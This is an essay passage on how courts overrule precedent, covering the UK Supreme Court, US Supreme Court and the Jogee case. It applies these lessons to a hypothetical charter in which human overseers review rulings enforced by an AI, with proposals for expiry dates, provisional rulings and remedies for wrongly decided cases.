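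The Law Lords used the new power sparingly. In the lecture *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*, Burrows (2024), one of the court's judges, counts 14 explicit uses up to 2009, when the Supreme Court replaced the Law Lords, and three since. The first was apparently in a 1972 case about a six-year-old boy injured on a live railway line beside a fence that had been broken for months. The Law Lords held that the railway owed him a limited duty of care, and overruled a 1929 decision that had denied trespassers any such duty for 43 years.

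Reed explains that the Court won't overrule a decision just because today's judges would have decided it differently. If one majority could replace another's reasonable view with its own, a later majority could restore the first view, and no decision would be final. The judges are more willing to overrule a decision that causes uncertainty, practical difficulty or injustice, and they find it easier to reconsider a recent one because fewer people are likely to have relied on it. They may leave complicated reforms to Parliament. In 2015 they overruled a 1985 decision that had left doctors to judge how much to tell their patients, partly because patients had come to expect to share in decisions about their treatment.

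The US Supreme Court considers similar factors when deciding whether to overrule a constitutional precedent. It asks how well the earlier court reasoned, whether the rule works in practice, whether it fits related decisions, whether facts have changed, and how far people have relied on it. These factors guide the justices' arguments more than they determine the outcome. When the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, the majority and the dissenters discussed many of the same factors and reached opposite conclusions.

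An AI enforcer's records could make some of these factors easier to judge by showing the overseers how many disputes a ruling had caused, how many exceptions they had since made to it, and how many students had started courses while it was in force. The records would not show whether the overseers' reasoning was sound. The overseers also need wider grounds for changing a ruling than Canadian trial judges have under *Bedford*, because a test that requires a new legal issue or changed circumstances offers no remedy for a ruling that was wrong when they made it.

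The charter should also make it somewhat harder to overrule a ruling than to make one. The UK Supreme Court normally sits in panels of five but uses at least seven when a party asks it to depart from precedent, so that five judges can't replace the view of an earlier five. Four of the seven could still undo a unanimous decision. A charter could require five votes out of seven, but accept four when the old ruling keeps people from leaving, because a mistake of that kind does more lasting harm.

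Overseers may want to keep a ruling even when no rule requires it. *Precedent as Permission* argues that past decisions help judges without binding them, because judges can use them to reach a fairly good answer quickly and to resist political pressure. If a powerful community demanded a reversal of the woman's ruling, the overseers could cite that ruling and decline to reconsider the case.

Whenever overseers overrule an earlier ruling, they should say so and enter it in the register. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court rejected a 2007 decision on interest, which saved the tax authority around £4–5 billion. Nobody had asked the Court to overrule the decision, only five judges sat, and they did not mention the Practice Statement. Burrows, who had been one of the authority's lawyers, thinks the Court should avoid overruling decisions without saying so, partly because readers may wrongly conclude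 that it has overruled a decision.

### Expiry dates and provisional rulings

An expiry date removes a ruling without anyone having to prove it wrong. If the overseers had to rule afresh after every 200 of the 1,000 cases, there would be five referrals instead of one. The expected number of wrong decisions would still be 50, but the standard deviation would fall from 218 to 97. This works only if the overseers decide again each time, because a panel that renews the old ruling after a glance will repeat any mistake in it. A new panel should therefore reach its own answer before reading the previous one.

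A ruling that an AI enforcer applies should expire based on the number of cases as well as time, because a ruling that lasts five years might affect three people or thirty thousand. The charter could set the limit at five years or 200 cases, whichever comes first, and keep the ruling in force for a short period after that while the overseers reconsider it, so that members aren't left without an answer.

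Rulings could stay provisional until three panels have each decided one member's case, with the majority view then binding the enforcer in the other 997. If each panel is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. Three referrals would therefore cut the expected number of wrong decisions from 50 to about 7. This is nearly as good as correction after a 1 per cent chance of exposure, and it doesn't depend on frightened members complaining. Using both would reduce the total to about 1.

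This approach disadvantages the first three members, who may get different answers to the same question. Provisional rulings are also of little use for a rare type of case, since years might pass before the third one arrived. For such cases, the overseers could convene a larger panel straight away or have a wider body ratify the ruling.

### Cases already decided

By the time the overseers withdraw a wrong ruling, it may have harmed 100 members. British courts have faced the same problem. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that courts had got the law on murder wrong some thirty years earlier. They had since convicted people who joined in a crime and foresaw that a companion might kill, even if they never meant to encourage or help him. The Court did not cancel the old convictions, and anyone whose time to appeal had run out would have to show a "substantial injustice" to get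 permission to appeal.

Claims for money raise the opposite problem, because they can stay open for too long. The Law Lords held in 2006 that a person who paid money under a mistaken view of unsettled law discovered the mistake only when a final court settled the point. The time limit for reclaiming the money started only then, so there was often effectively no limit. In 2020 the Supreme Court overruled that decision. The time limit now runs from when a reasonably diligent person could have known there was a real possibility of a mistake.

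A charter can be more generous than *Jogee*, because the enforcer keeps a record of every case in which it applied the ruling. On the day the overseers withdraw a ruling it used to hold people over their debts, the enforcer should, without waiting for members to complain, release everyone it still holds on that ground and notify those who paid to leave, so they can ask for their money back. The overseers would have to decide what compensation to offer for the months people lost.

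If the withdrawn ruling was too generous, the enforcer should not bring back members who left under it. They did what the overseers had told them they could do, and some will have jobs and families elsewhere. The community might still have a claim for the money, but if a member relied on the ruling, the overseers should reject the claim or at least give her time to pay.

Cases are easier to reopen after one wrong binding ruling than after many wrong case-only rulings. If a binding ruling was wrong, the register shows which ruling it was and the enforcer's log lists everyone it affected. If the overseers made 50 mistakes among 1,000 case-only rulings, the conflicting results show that something went wrong, but somebody has to work out which answer was right and reopen each of the 50 cases separately.
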